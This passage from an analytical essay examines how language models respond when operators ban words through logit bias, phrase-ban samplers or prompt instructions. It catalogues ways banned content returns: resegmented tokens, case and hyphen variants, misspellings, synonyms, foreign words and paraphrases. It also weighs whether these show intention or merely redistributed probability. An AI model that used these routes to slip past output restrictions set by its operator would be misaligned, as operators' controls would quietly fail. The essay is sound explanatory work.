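# When banned words reappear in other forms: what language models' workarounds show about communicative intention

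## How words are banned and what is inferred from the result

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. An operator, the person or company that deploys a model and sets how it generates text, can forbid some of those pieces. The forbidden word then disappears from the output, but its meaning often remains. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives an example in its help pages. An app writes recipes for a cook who has no pot, so the operator blocks "pot", and the recipe may then call for a "saucepan". OpenAI counts this as a success, although a saucepan is arguably a kind of pot.

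A workaround is output that conveys a banned word's content in another form. Form means the exact string of characters, and content means what the string conveys to a competent reader. The term "workaround" doesn't imply a purpose, because whether the model has one is in dispute. When a person finds a second way to say something, we normally conclude that they had something to say. Whether the same conclusion follows for a language model depends a good deal on what a ban does to the process that produces the text.

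### From scores to words

Language models process text in tokens, units that are often words or parts of words. According to *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an explainer from the developers of the game AI Dungeon, the older OpenAI model GPT-3 works neither word by word nor letter by letter, and was trained to predict the next token in a document.

At each step the model takes in all the text so far, which includes both the prompt and its own output, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This raw score is the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

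$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a recipe that has reached "Bring the water to the boil in a large", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens are in the running: " pot" with a logit of 5, " saucepan" with 3 and " pan" with 2. Softmax gives them about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the gaps between logits matter. Add 10 to all three and the percentages stay the same.

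The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. Operators can adjust the draw. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, lists a "temperature" setting that makes the output more random or more focused, and a "top_p" setting that limits the draw to the most probable tokens. The software adds the drawn token to the text, and the model scores the entire vocabulary again for the next position, so a different token can change everything after it.

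A token ban lowers a token's logit so far that sampling will not pick it. In OpenAI's interface, the operator does this with the logit_bias parameter, supplying a list of token IDs, each with a value between −100 and 100. The interface adds that value to the token's logit before sampling. Adding −100 multiplies the term $e^{z_i}$ by $e^{-100}$, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To keep even a 1% chance after that, a token would need to have led the rest of the vocabulary combined by about 95. In the recipe, " pot" leads by less than 2. Even so, OpenAI says only that a value of −100 "should" result in a ban.

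Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can set a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) does this to a model's top candidates at the start of each word. The probability that a banned token loses goes to the remaining tokens.

The ban takes effect after the model has computed its scores for that step. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or add any notice to the text the model processes at the next step.

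Milder penalties can leave most of the listed words in place. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach had DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight AI-written articles with a bias of −8 on words typical of AI prose. That bias cuts a token's odds about 3,000-fold, but 180 of the 264 listed words in the source articles survived the edit. This is probably because a model editing an article mostly copies it, and when it copies, its top token can have a probability close to 100%. A token that starts at 99.97% still has about an even chance after a bias of −8. When Schmalbach used a bias of −100 in a test run, every listed word disappeared, but the model then repeated the same text until it reached the output limit.

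### Why a word is harder to ban than a token

People want to ban words, but a model's vocabulary consists of tokens, and one word can correspond to several of them. OpenAI gives the example of "time", which a model will very probably produce after "Once upon a". To prevent this, the operator has to block both "time" (ID 2435) and " time" with a space in front (ID 640). These are separate tokens because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, commonly include the space before a word in the word's own token. With the bias for both set to −100, the model in OpenAI's example continues "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary."

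With "time" banned, the text continued as "Once upon a midnight dreary", from the first line of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Nothing in that line substitutes for "time". The ban led to another familiar text that starts with the same three words. It therefore succeeded without producing a workaround, and anyone counting workarounds has to count cases like this too.

Operators do overlook the leading space. In *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who wanted to stop the model from opening its refusals with "I'm sorry" found that banning "sorry" had no effect, but banning " sorry", with a leading space, worked.

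A capitalised or plural form of a word can have its own ID, as can a form with a space before it. IDs are specific to a tokenizer, so a list made for one model may block arbitrary tokens in another. OpenAI's recipe example lists only one ID for "pot", which probably leaves a variant unblocked, judging by OpenAI's own "time" example. Typical vocabularies also contain short fragments and single characters, so a model can in principle assemble a blocked word from unblocked pieces.

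Blocking the pieces of a banned word as well creates the opposite problem, because it also blocks other words. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first piece would block every other word that starts with the token "cat". Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, ran into this problem when they had two models play Taboo in Italian. In this party game, a player describes a target word without using any of the words on a forbidden list. For one version of the game, they reduced each forbidden word to its stem and masked every token that formed the beginning of a stem or that began with one. This blocked inflected and derived forms, which the rules of Taboo also forbid, but it also blocked some tokens needed for legal descriptions.

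A reply in another forum thread, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, says that logit_bias suppresses a particular token and was never meant to suppress words or concepts.

### Phrase bans

A phrase ban takes effect only after the model has generated the banned phrase. The system then goes back to where the phrase began and generates again without it. The best-described example is the Antislop sampler, which Paech and colleagues built to remove "slop", their term for words and phrases that models use far more than people do, such as "tapestry" or "voice barely above a whisper".

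1. The model generates a token, and the sampler keeps a record of the tokens so far together with the scores at each position.
2. After each token the sampler scans the text for any pattern on its list. A pattern can be a word, a phrase, or a template such as "It's not X, it's Y".
3. On a match, the sampler goes back to the first token of the pattern and lowers that token's probability at that position.
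4. It draws again from the adjusted probabilities, having thrown out candidates that are too improbable to be coherent.
5. If the draw produces the same token anyway, the sampler lets it through and ignores the violation at that spot from then on. Otherwise it could loop forever.

The reduction in step 3 follows a formula,

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. At *s* = 0 nothing changes. At *s* = 1 the probability falls by a factor of ten billion, which amounts to a complete ban. The filter in step 4 has the name min-p, and it discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

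Paech and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list, with *s* at 0.2 and the min-p fraction at 0.1. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back to the point before "Tapestry". The word had a probability of 0.99 there, and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable. That is below the one-tenth threshold, so min-p discards "Mural" and the sampler picks "Tapestry" again. This is the intended behaviour, since the user asked about tapestries. With *s* at 0.4, the same formula cuts "Tapestry" to about 0.0001, below "Mural", and the essay would probably begin by naming a different subject.

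The sampler acts only on a complete match, so banning "catatonic" leaves "cat" available for every other word. This precision lets Paech and colleagues use lists of 8,000 patterns, whereas plain token banning became unusable at 2,000. Candussio and colleagues use a similar method in another version of their Taboo game. Their program lets the model finish each word, then compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If it finds a match, it goes back and blocks the word's first token at that position only.

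When the sampler goes back, it deletes the banned text, so the model continues from the same words as before, with no trace of the failed attempt. In the version that handles templates, the sampler redraws from the scores it stored the first time, so the token that begins the workaround was scored before the ban had any effect.

### Told bans

The third method is a told ban, which puts the prohibition in the prompt, so that it is part of the text the model processes. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, includes a ready-made instruction to avoid "delve", "foster", "leverage" and several stock phrases.

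When a ban is given only as an instruction, nothing enforces it. It works only as far as the instruction shifts the model's scores, although it can shift all of them, from the first token of the answer onwards. Schmalbach gave GPT-5.6 Sol a list of 93 words to avoid while it edited articles. The listed words appeared once in total across five edits made with the list, and 11 times across five made without it. Two of the edits made with the list also dropped or changed information, which none of the others did. Paech and colleagues warn that naming a word may also make the model more likely to use it, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

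The Taboo experiment allows a more direct comparison because Candussio and colleagues used the same 194 cards throughout. Without a forbidden list, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, kept within the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions. Telling it the forbidden words raised this to 91.2%, and masking tokens raised it to 98.5%. When told the forbidden words, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% if it could reason in writing before answering, and 72.2% if it could not. Telling current models which words are forbidden can therefore keep those words out almost as well as enforcing the ban.

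Told bans and silent bans provide quite different evidence about intention, though. Under a told ban, the ban is in the model's input, so the model can adapt to it in advance, as a human player does. But the same prompt often supplies the goal. A Taboo prompt asks for a description of the target word, so a model that describes the target by other means is doing what the user requested. Under a silent token or phrase ban, nobody has asked for a substitute, so the persistence of the content looks more like the model's own contribution. However, the model's input contains no sign of the ban.

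### Which models still accept a token ban

Fewer models support logit_bias than the documentation suggests. OpenAI still defines the parameter for its Chat Completions interface, but warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its 2025 documentation listed logit_bias among the parameters that do not work with reasoning models.

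In July 2026 Schmalbach tried the logit_bias parameter on nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6 Luna, and all nine returned an error. He also notes that Anthropic's interface for its Claude models has no such parameter. His tests predate GPT-6. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 lists several sampling parameters that developers should remove when reasoning is on. The list does not include logit_bias, so whether the GPT-6 models accept it is unconfirmed.

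Schmalbach reports that on 29 July 2026 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, listed 115 model entries as supporting logit_bias. They included the open models DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Llama 3.3 70B, as well as the older GPT-4o. OpenRouter's own listing also shows support for an OpenAI chat model from May 2026. But a listing is weak evidence, because Schmalbach found one endpoint that advertised support and rejected every request that used it, and another that accepted a ban of −100 and ignored it. An experimenter who did not check for the second fault could easily conclude that a model had got around a ban that never took effect.

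Phrase bans face a similar limit. The networked version of the Antislop sampler needs the service to return the probabilities of the top tokens, which OpenAI's guide says to stop requesting from GPT-6 when reasoning is on. So outsiders can study silent bans mainly on open models and older commercial ones, and can largely study only told bans on the newest closed models.

### The argument from workarounds to intention

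The inference from workarounds to something that the model means to say has four premises.

1. When an operator bans a word, its content often returns in another form.
2. This happens because the model represents the content apart from its wording.
3. Holding an end fixed while varying the means is evidence of intention.
4. The intention is communicative.

Therefore, a communicative intention survives the operator's ban.

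We ordinarily infer what people mean to communicate from how they work around a restriction. If a lawyer stops a witness from naming her employer and she says "the firm on Mill Street with the green door", nobody doubts that she means to identify the employer, largely because she found another way to do so. When the speaker is a language model, each step of this inference needs its own support.

Premise 1 is about frequency, so testing it requires counts. Somebody has to ban a fixed set of words, collect all the output, including the Poe verses and the repetition loops, and check whether a reader who sees only the output can recover the banned content. The counts also need to be compared with unrestricted output, since some recipes use "saucepan" even without a ban. The test also needs a standard for how close a substitute must be. "Saucepan" is narrower than "pot", and if any kitchen word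 counts as the same content, the premise is too easy to satisfy.

The second premise is a claim about causes inside the model. It requires an internal state that stays much the same across different wordings of one content and changes when the content changes. Altering that state must also alter which workarounds appear. A rival account, the redistribution explanation, holds that workarounds occur because a ban moves probability to the remaining tokens, some of which carry the same content. In the three-token recipe above, " saucepan" is just the next most probable token. Evidence for premise 2 would have to be something that the redistribution explanation does not predict on its own.

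Premise 3 is philosophical and would have to hold for anything that acts, not only models. It requires a way to distinguish an end that a system holds from an outcome that an observer picks out afterwards. A river flows around a boulder and still reaches the sea, but no one thinks it wants to get there. The premise is only that fixed ends and varied means are evidence of intention, not proof, so this pattern has to be more likely where there is an intention than where there is none, by enough to matter.

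Premise 4 requires a communicative intention. On the standard account, from the philosopher Paul Grice, this is an intention to produce an effect in an audience partly through the audience's recognising that intention. Many intentions don't meet this definition, such as that of someone who writes a private diary in code, deliberately changing the form and keeping the content with no audience in mind. Workarounds would support the premise only if they depended in some way on what a reader could be expected to recognise, for instance by becoming more explicit for a reader who knows less.

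The conclusion also requires the intention to come first, because an intention can survive a ban only if it existed before the ban took effect. In the recipe, it would have to exist by the words "in a large", before the operator's list of token IDs had changed any scores.

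## Kinds of workaround, from respelling to paraphrase

According to premise 1, a banned word's content often returns in another form. The new form may be the same word with a capital letter, or a sentence that shares no words with the original. This difference matters for premise 2, because changing only a word's spelling gives no sign that a model represents the content apart from the wording. The table sorts workarounds by how far they depart from the banned form. In its invented examples, an operator has banned "two", and a user asks how many hands a person has.

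| Kind | What the reader sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resegmentation | The banned string itself, built from other tokens | "two", from the tokens "t" and "wo" |
| Case or spacing variant | The same letters, with a capital, space or hyphen changed | "Two" |
| Misspelling | A wrong string that a reader takes for the banned word | "twp" |
| Synonym | A different word with the same or nearly the same content | "a pair" |
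| Paraphrase | Several words that convey the content only together | "one at the end of each arm" |

### The same string from other tokens

A tokenizer splits a given word the same way every time, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cat" with a space in front, which can be encoded as a single token, as a space followed by "cat", or as a space followed by "c" and "at". The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a ban applies only to certain tokens, a model can still produce the word through any segmentation that avoids them.

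A banned word that returns split into different tokens shows almost nothing about meaning. The reader sees the same string the operator tried to remove, so the ban has failed and the word is not strictly a workaround. Anyone counting workarounds should leave it out. Phrase bans don't have this problem because they check the text.

Zheng and colleagues split questions into randomly chosen pieces and gave them to three instruct models, which are language models further trained to follow instructions. The most robust, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, kept an average of 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks. The models consistently answered in the standard segmentation, so reading odd segmentations doesn't seem to make models write them. Zheng and colleagues banned no words, so their result concerns reading, but it suggests that an instruct model that has to build a word from unusual pieces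 can still make sense of what it has written.

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) found that models asked to replace a word sometimes resegmented it instead. They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and told open models from four families to replace each bracketed word and change nothing else. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models replaced some words and returned others unchanged with the same tokens. In the remaining cases, the model produced new tokens that spelled the old word, which Ayoobi and colleagues call a phantom edit. In one example, "unbelievable", normally one token, came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable".

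Ayoobi and colleagues write that the models "believe" they have made a replacement because the token IDs are new, but the results don't require such a belief. If the models did believe this, they would be mistaking a change of tokens for a change of word, which would be a problem for anyone arguing from workarounds to meaning. In a closer look at Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits swapped a single token for another. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this largely to pairs that differ only in a leading space. The brackets may explain many of these pairs. A word's token normally includes a leading space in running text but not directly after an opening bracket, so a model that copies the word but adds or drops the brackets will change its token ID.

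Phantom edits aren't evidence of working around a ban either, because the prompt asked for a replacement and no token was off limits. Ayoobi and colleagues came closer in a follow-up, where they masked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, which amounts to a token ban. The share of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5%, and the models more often produced a different word. A small number still found another way to spell the old one. But the new words don't show that the model had something of its own to say, because the instruction was to find new words.

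### Capitals, spaces and insertions

A banned word can also return in a variant missing from the operator's list. Section 1's forum thread about the space before "sorry", AI.Dev's *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, includes a three-step test of this. AI.Dev asked an OpenAI model from March 2023 to tell a joke, with the temperature set to 0 so that the model would always pick its top-scoring token.

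1. With "red" banned in the version without a leading space, the joke was "Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing!"
2. With the spaced version banned instead, the tomato turned "bright-red".
3. With the spaced version and "-red" both banned, it turned "bright pink".

The hyphen in the second joke allowed the banned word to reappear because "-red" is a separate token. The third joke belongs with the synonyms below.

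In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-3.5-turbo *Does Not* register logit_bias*, a user gave the model "Once upon a" and banned the token "time" without a leading space, which would normally open the reply. The model repeated "a" and then continued with " time", the token with a leading space, which the user had not banned. One participant wrote that the AI "just figured out how to start the response it wanted".

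A more ordinary explanation fits just as well. With its usual opening blocked, the model fell back on another plausible one, repeating the prompt's last word, "a", after which the spaced token for "time" was again very likely. In a further test in the same thread, the reply repeated the "a" again but apparently continued with a different phrase. If so, the model did not add the extra letter in order to reach "time". The participant who posted that test attributed the repetition partly to the model's training as a chat partner, which makes it bad at finishing someone else's sentence.

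Latitude, the company that makes AI Dungeon, found the same gap on a larger scale. Players could once ban words from their stories, and many used the feature to avoid whole subjects. Latitude's *About Banned Words* explains why the company withdrew it. A player who banned "car" could still get "Car", and might see "cartoon" and "scar" less often. Players were frustrated when subjects they had tried to exclude kept appearing.

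A complete list of banned forms can be long even for one punctuation mark. *Squash the em-dash*, a script by sam-paech (apparently Samuel Paech, of the Antislop sampler), bans the em dash in an OpenAI chat model. The script, last updated in October 2025, lists 54 tokens. Some are the dash alone, with or without a space, and others are long runs of dashes or a dash joined to a following word such as "and", "but" or "which". The list also includes two similar marks of nearly the same length, because the model could still use them if only the em dash were banned. The script still permits the short hyphen, so the model can set off a clause with a hyphen between spaces, which most readers will take for a dash.

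Phrase bans miss variants just as easily, because they match exact strings. Sukino maintains a list of banned phrases for people who run models on their own computers, and 80 of its entries target a single cliché about eyes. They combine five lead-ins (among them "her", "his" and "their") with "eye" or "eyes" and eight endings such as "gleam", "glint" and "sparkl". In *Banned tokens list*, an undated discussion started by Bruhmomentis, Sukino says that some models respond with typos such as "his eyeglinted", and that a model may also put a colour in front of the eyes. "Her green eyes glinted" doesn't match "her eyes glint", and Sukino wasn't prepared to ban every colour.

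The maintainer explains that the phrase is already too probable by the time the ban applies. He or she suggests banning an earlier part of the phrase, starting from "his", "her" or "their" eyes, and giving the model a chance to end the sentence there. On this account, words already written, such as "his eyes", largely settle what comes next, so a ban has to act before them to change the content.

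All these variants are evidence mainly of gaps in the operator's list. Their content is unchanged, but so is nearly all of their form.

### Misspellings

Shapley tested what OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 do when the word "two" is banned. GPT-4 answered "too", "to" and "twp". The first two sound like "two", and the third looks like a typing slip, since "p" is next to "o" on an English keyboard. A reader who knows the question could recover the number from any of them.

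In that sense the content survived a change of form, so a misspelling is better evidence than a capital letter. But the misspelling depends on the word "two", not on the number. "Twp" resembles "two" in its letters and has no connection to how many hands there are. People make these mistakes too, and models learn from text full of them. A model could therefore have learned that "too" and "twp" sometimes appear where "two" belongs, without representing the number separately from its name.

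Misspellings can also have a cause unrelated to the banned content. Zheng and colleagues split questions into single characters and gave them to some base models, which are trained only to predict text. When asked for a recipe, one model replied with strings such as "haviin" and "hoome", though its reply still showed some grasp of the request. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to imitation, with the models treating the split text as a series of spelling mistakes and continuing in the same style. Instruct models mostly did not do this, because they treat the question and their answer as separate turns. So if a ban forces an odd string into a base model's text, later misspellings may imitate that string. A careful experimenter would check whether the model also misspells words that were never banned.

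### Synonyms

When the model uses a synonym, it abandons the spelling of the banned word. The "saucepan" in OpenAI's recipe is one example, and Shapley's tests include a longer one. He suppressed "world" and then each replacement in turn, and the model produced "planet", "globe", "earth" and "universe".

A typing slip wouldn't turn "world" into "planet", so the words must be connected by their meanings or by the contexts in which they occur. These are hard to separate because words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and a model that had learned only the contexts would probably make the same substitutions. The two sides therefore disagree most directly over synonyms, which both premise 2 and the redistribution explanation predict.

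The content also changes along the chain. "The longest river in the world" and "the longest river on the planet" make the same claim, but "the longest river in the universe" does not. Testers could easily miss this drift if they compared each word only with the one before it, so they should always compare it with the original word.

The tomato joke raises a different difficulty. If the banned content was the colour red, it was lost when the tomato turned pink. But the joke depends on the tomato blushing, and a tomato that turns pink has blushed. Whether this counts as a workaround depends on whether the content that matters is the word's or the joke's. An experimenter should decide this before seeing the result, because afterwards it could be counted either way.

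Synonyms can come from another language. Bruhmomentis complained that a model was using the Spanish "ojos" to get around the list's bans on phrases with "eye", and planned to ban that too. The maintainer called it "a classic one". Spanish readers would recognise the content at once, though some English readers would not understand the word. If such cases are common, they are more interesting than "planet" for "world", because Spanish words rarely appear in the middle of an English sentence. But Bruhmomentis neither names the model nor quotes the output, so the rest of the sentence might already have been in Spanish, or a Spanish-speaking character might have been talking.

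### Paraphrases

A paraphrase conveys the content through several words, none of which conveys it alone. The ban on " sorry" may have produced one. Without the ban, the model refused to supply someone's phone number by saying that it was sorry, that it had no access to personal information, and that privacy was important. With the ban, the reply began "I'm afraid I cannot" and gave only privacy as the reason. The developer noted that the refusal remained but had taken "a different shape".

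Here the output kept the refusal and a trace of the apology but lost one of the two reasons. It is unclear how much of this is due to the ban. The developer did not set the temperature to 0, so the software was drawing tokens at random, and a second run without any ban might also have come out differently. "I'm afraid I cannot" is also a stock phrase, and a model that has learned several standard openings for a refusal can switch to another without composing a new one.

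A newly composed paraphrase would be better evidence. Suppose a model answers the question about hands with "one at the end of each arm". The word "one" is the wrong number on its own, and only the whole phrase gives the right answer. The model can't produce this by picking a single high-scoring substitute for "two". It has to choose several tokens, each scored after the last, that together convey the number. That is closer to what premise 2 describes, in which something stays constant while the wording changes. It doesn't settle the matter, since the tokens in an ordinary sentence also fit together, and once a familiar phrase has begun, the rest tends to follow.

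Schmalbach's experiment with edited articles gives some idea of how well content is preserved when a penalty makes a model reword longer passages. He measured the share of five-word sequences that each edit had in common with its source. The average was 0.982 without the penalty and 0.896 with it. The penalty left most of the listed words in place, but removing one word disrupts up to five of these sequences and can change the text after it. Seven of the eight penalised articles still preserved the original's facts, names and degree of certainty.

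That is a good survival rate, but the model had the full source article in its prompt, with an instruction to preserve every fact, name and qualification. Schmalbach, not the model, specified what had to stay the same. The experiment shows that a model can usually preserve supplied content while a penalty changes its wording. A model answering a question from its own training has no source text to copy, so the same success there would be better evidence about premise 2.

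### False answers, new subjects and gibberish

Bans also produce text that doesn't convey the banned content. With "two" banned, GPT-3.5 told Shapley that humans have four hands. The sentence is grammatical and has a number word in the right place, but it is false. A person who knew the answer could easily express it without "two" and would be unlikely to say "four" instead. This suggests that, at least in this case, GPT-3.5 was filling the gap with a word of the right type. GPT-4's "too" and "twp" are odd answers, but they aren't wrong about the number.

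A few answers from two models aren't enough to show that this contrast reflects progress, with the stronger model holding on to the content and the weaker one losing it. GPT-4 might just have given more probability to misspellings, and nothing in its answers suggests that it would have found a correct phrase such as "a pair" if the misspellings had been banned too.

Other bans lead the model to change the subject. When variants of "Paris" were suppressed, the older GPT-3 responded to a question about the capital of France with "France is a country", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The line from "The Raven" that replaced "Once upon a time" is another example, although it is unclear which model produced it. The code in OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability* names gpt-3.5-turbo, but its two IDs for "time" differ from the 1712 and 892 that the thread about the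 repeated letter gives for that model. According to a reply in another thread, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, all the current models used the newer tokenizer, so the IDs on the help page would have come from an older one. An older model therefore probably produced the Poe line, and anyone who ran the printed code on gpt-3.5-turbo would have left "time" unblocked.

In the one penalised article that failed Schmalbach's check of meaning, the model changed the name of an entity and dropped "appears", one of the words he had penalised. Dropping it turned a cautious observation into a flat assertion. A reader who saw only the edited article would have had no reason to suspect that a qualification was missing. This kind of failure is the easiest to miscount as a success, because most of the sentence's content is still there.

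Gibberish is easier to spot. Under the same penalty, "That detail matters because" became "That details why", which isn't English. Schmalbach attributes this to the list, which specifies which tokens to avoid but not which replacements would be grammatical. His full ban at −100 led to the endless repetition described earlier. If a model meant to say something, we would expect it to express roughly the same content under a stronger ban, perhaps in clumsier words. In this test the content disappeared along with the words. But a ban that strong covers every listed token at every step, and a person under a comparable restriction might also fall silent.

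### Cases without a denominator

Most of these cases are anecdotes from a biased sample. People post to a forum when a ban has a puzzling or funny result, and someone who gets a dull sentence on another subject has nothing to report. The posters don't say how many prompts they tried, and neither Bruhmomentis nor the list's maintainer says how often a banned phrase came back. The cases show that each kind of outcome can occur, but they don't establish that workarounds are more common than failures, which the word "often" in premise 1 requires.

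Many of them also concern models that OpenAI has since retired, such as the version of GPT-3.5 that produced the tomato jokes. The more recent material is limited in other ways. The dash script has no sample output, so it shows the effort needed to ban the mark but not what the model writes in its place. Schmalbach's 2026 test includes counts and a comparison without the ban, but it covers only eight articles, and he counted the listed words that disappeared without classifying what replaced them.

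Sometimes the ban did not work, as with the endpoint that ignored Schmalbach's −100 setting. Latitude reports that AI Dungeon's Banned Words feature had "zero effect" on newer models, so a banned word in their stories was not a workaround.

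## The explanation from redistributed probability

According to the redistribution explanation, a model can produce a workaround without any purpose, because banning a word only raises the probability of wordings that were already available. Much of this can be checked with arithmetic alone.

### What a ban does to the remaining tokens

Let $B$ be the set of banned tokens at one step, and let $p(B)$ be the total probability that the model gave them. A full ban removes their terms from the softmax formula. The logit of an allowed token $x$ stays as it was, which makes its new probability

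$$p'(x) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_{j \notin B} e^{z_j}}$$

Now divide the top and bottom by the old sum over the whole vocabulary. The top becomes $p(x)$, the token's old probability. The bottom becomes the combined old probability of all the allowed tokens, which is $1 - p(B)$. So

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(B)}$$

The ban multiplies every allowed token's probability by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them doesn't change. In the three-token recipe from the first section, banning " pot" leaves about 16% of the original probability. " saucepan" rises from 11% to 73%, and " pan" from 4% to 27%. " saucepan" is 2.7 times as likely as " pan" both before and after the ban.

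The formula has no term for meaning. If the second most likely token had been " microwave", the ban would have made that the most likely one instead. On this explanation, workarounds are common because words that fit the same place in a sentence often have similar meanings, and a model trained on human writing gives some probability to many of them.

### The "Paris" case

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, the explainer from AI Dungeon's developers, is unusually helpful because it includes the scores behind a workaround. The developers asked GPT-3 for the capital of France at temperature 0 and printed the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely first tokens. In the table, the percentages without a ban come directly from those figures, and the formula above gives the rest.

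| First token | Log-probability | No ban | " Paris" banned | " Paris" and " par" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | −0.883 | 41.3% | 0 | 0 |
| " par" | −2.036 | 13.1% | 22.3% | 0 |
| " France" | −3.955 | 1.92% | 3.27% | 4.20% |
| " The" | −3.971 | 1.89% | 3.21% | 4.13% |
| " fr" | −4.022 | 1.79% | 3.05% | 3.93% |

The developers first gave " Paris" a bias of −10, which cuts its odds about 22,000-fold. GPT-3 answered " paris", in lower case, which it builds from the tokens " par" and "is". When they suppressed " par" as well, the answer became "France is a country". (Their last line of code has −1 for " Paris", but this is probably a misprint, since " Paris" would then have stayed in the lead with 25%.)

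Both replacements were already the next most probable options before the ban. Anyone with the first list could have predicted how each new answer would begin, without supposing that GPT-3 was trying to get its answer past the ban.

The second result was nearly a tie, though. With both tokens banned, " France" led " The" by 4.20% to 4.13%, a gap of 0.016 in logits. Another run in the explainer, with a bias of only −1 on " Paris", suggests how little that gap means. For a partial bias $b$ on a single token, the formula becomes

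$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{b}}{1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{b}}$$

The effect of a given bias therefore depends on the token's initial probability, which depends on the preceding text, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) also points out. For " Paris" the formula gives 20.6%, close to the published 20.1%. A bias on " Paris" should not change the gap between " France" and " The", but that gap shrank from 0.016 to 0.003. Something else must have shifted the scores slightly between runs, by almost as much as the original gap, so GPT-3 might well have begun with " The" on another run.

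So "France is a country" doesn't show that GPT-3 had lost the answer. The five listed tokens account for only 60% of the original probability. With both bans in place, the three that remain have about 12%, and unlisted tokens have the other 88%. Some of those may begin answers that identify Paris in another way. To find out how likely GPT-3 still was to identify Paris, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the complete answers that do so.

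### Adding up answers with the same content

Suppose a user asks how many legs an ant has, the operator has banned "six", and the model has only seven possible answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Complete answer | Content | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six" | six | 50% | 0 |
| "6" | six | 12% | 24% |
| "Half a dozen" | six | 8% | 16% |
| "Three pairs" | six | 5% | 10% |
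| "Eight" | eight | 15% | 30% |
| "Four" | four | 7% | 14% |
| "Ten" | ten | 3% | 6% |

The ban removes half of the probability, so the probability of every other answer doubles. The correct content falls from 75% to 50%, but it is still the most likely, ahead of eight at 30%.

In general, let $P(c)$ be the combined probability of all the answers that convey content $c$, and let $P(c \setminus B)$ be the part of it that belongs to answers without a banned word. If the ban removes whole answers and shares out their probability in proportion, the content's new probability is

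$$P'(c) = \frac{P(c \setminus B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

The denominator is the same for every content, so $c$ stays the most likely exactly when its unbanned forms have more total probability than those of any other content. Here they have 25%, compared with 15% for eight. If "six" had accounted for 65% of the original probability and the other correct forms for only 10%, eight would have become the most likely content.

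Even in the example as given, the most likely single answer after the ban is "Eight". If each answer begins with a different token, a model at temperature 0 will answer "Eight" every time, although half of its probability is on answers that mean six. GPT-3.5's "four hands", from Shapley's test, could have arisen this way, but we would need the scores to know.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the same problem in multiple-choice tests. Surface form competition is their term for different strings with the same content taking probability from each other. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". But a model can put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" gets more. Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA"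 above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

A string's probability can therefore be a poor guide to the probability of its content. Holtzman and colleagues show this with the words "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less likely if these are natural logarithms. When they reversed the order and measured how likely "the bar closed" was after each explanation, both scores were about −12, so the choice of wording had little effect on what GPT-3 predicted next.

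A ban removes the winner of this competition, so the wordings that lost to it can appear. How much probability those wordings have depends on the prompt. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that competition can matter much less than Holtzman and colleagues had supposed. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, then even if the remaining 10% all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 45% and "whirlpool bath" would still win. When the prompts listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruct models. This suggests that workarounds to a ban should be rarer when the prompt settles the wording in advance, because other wordings then have less probability.

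Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimate the totals for each content from samples.

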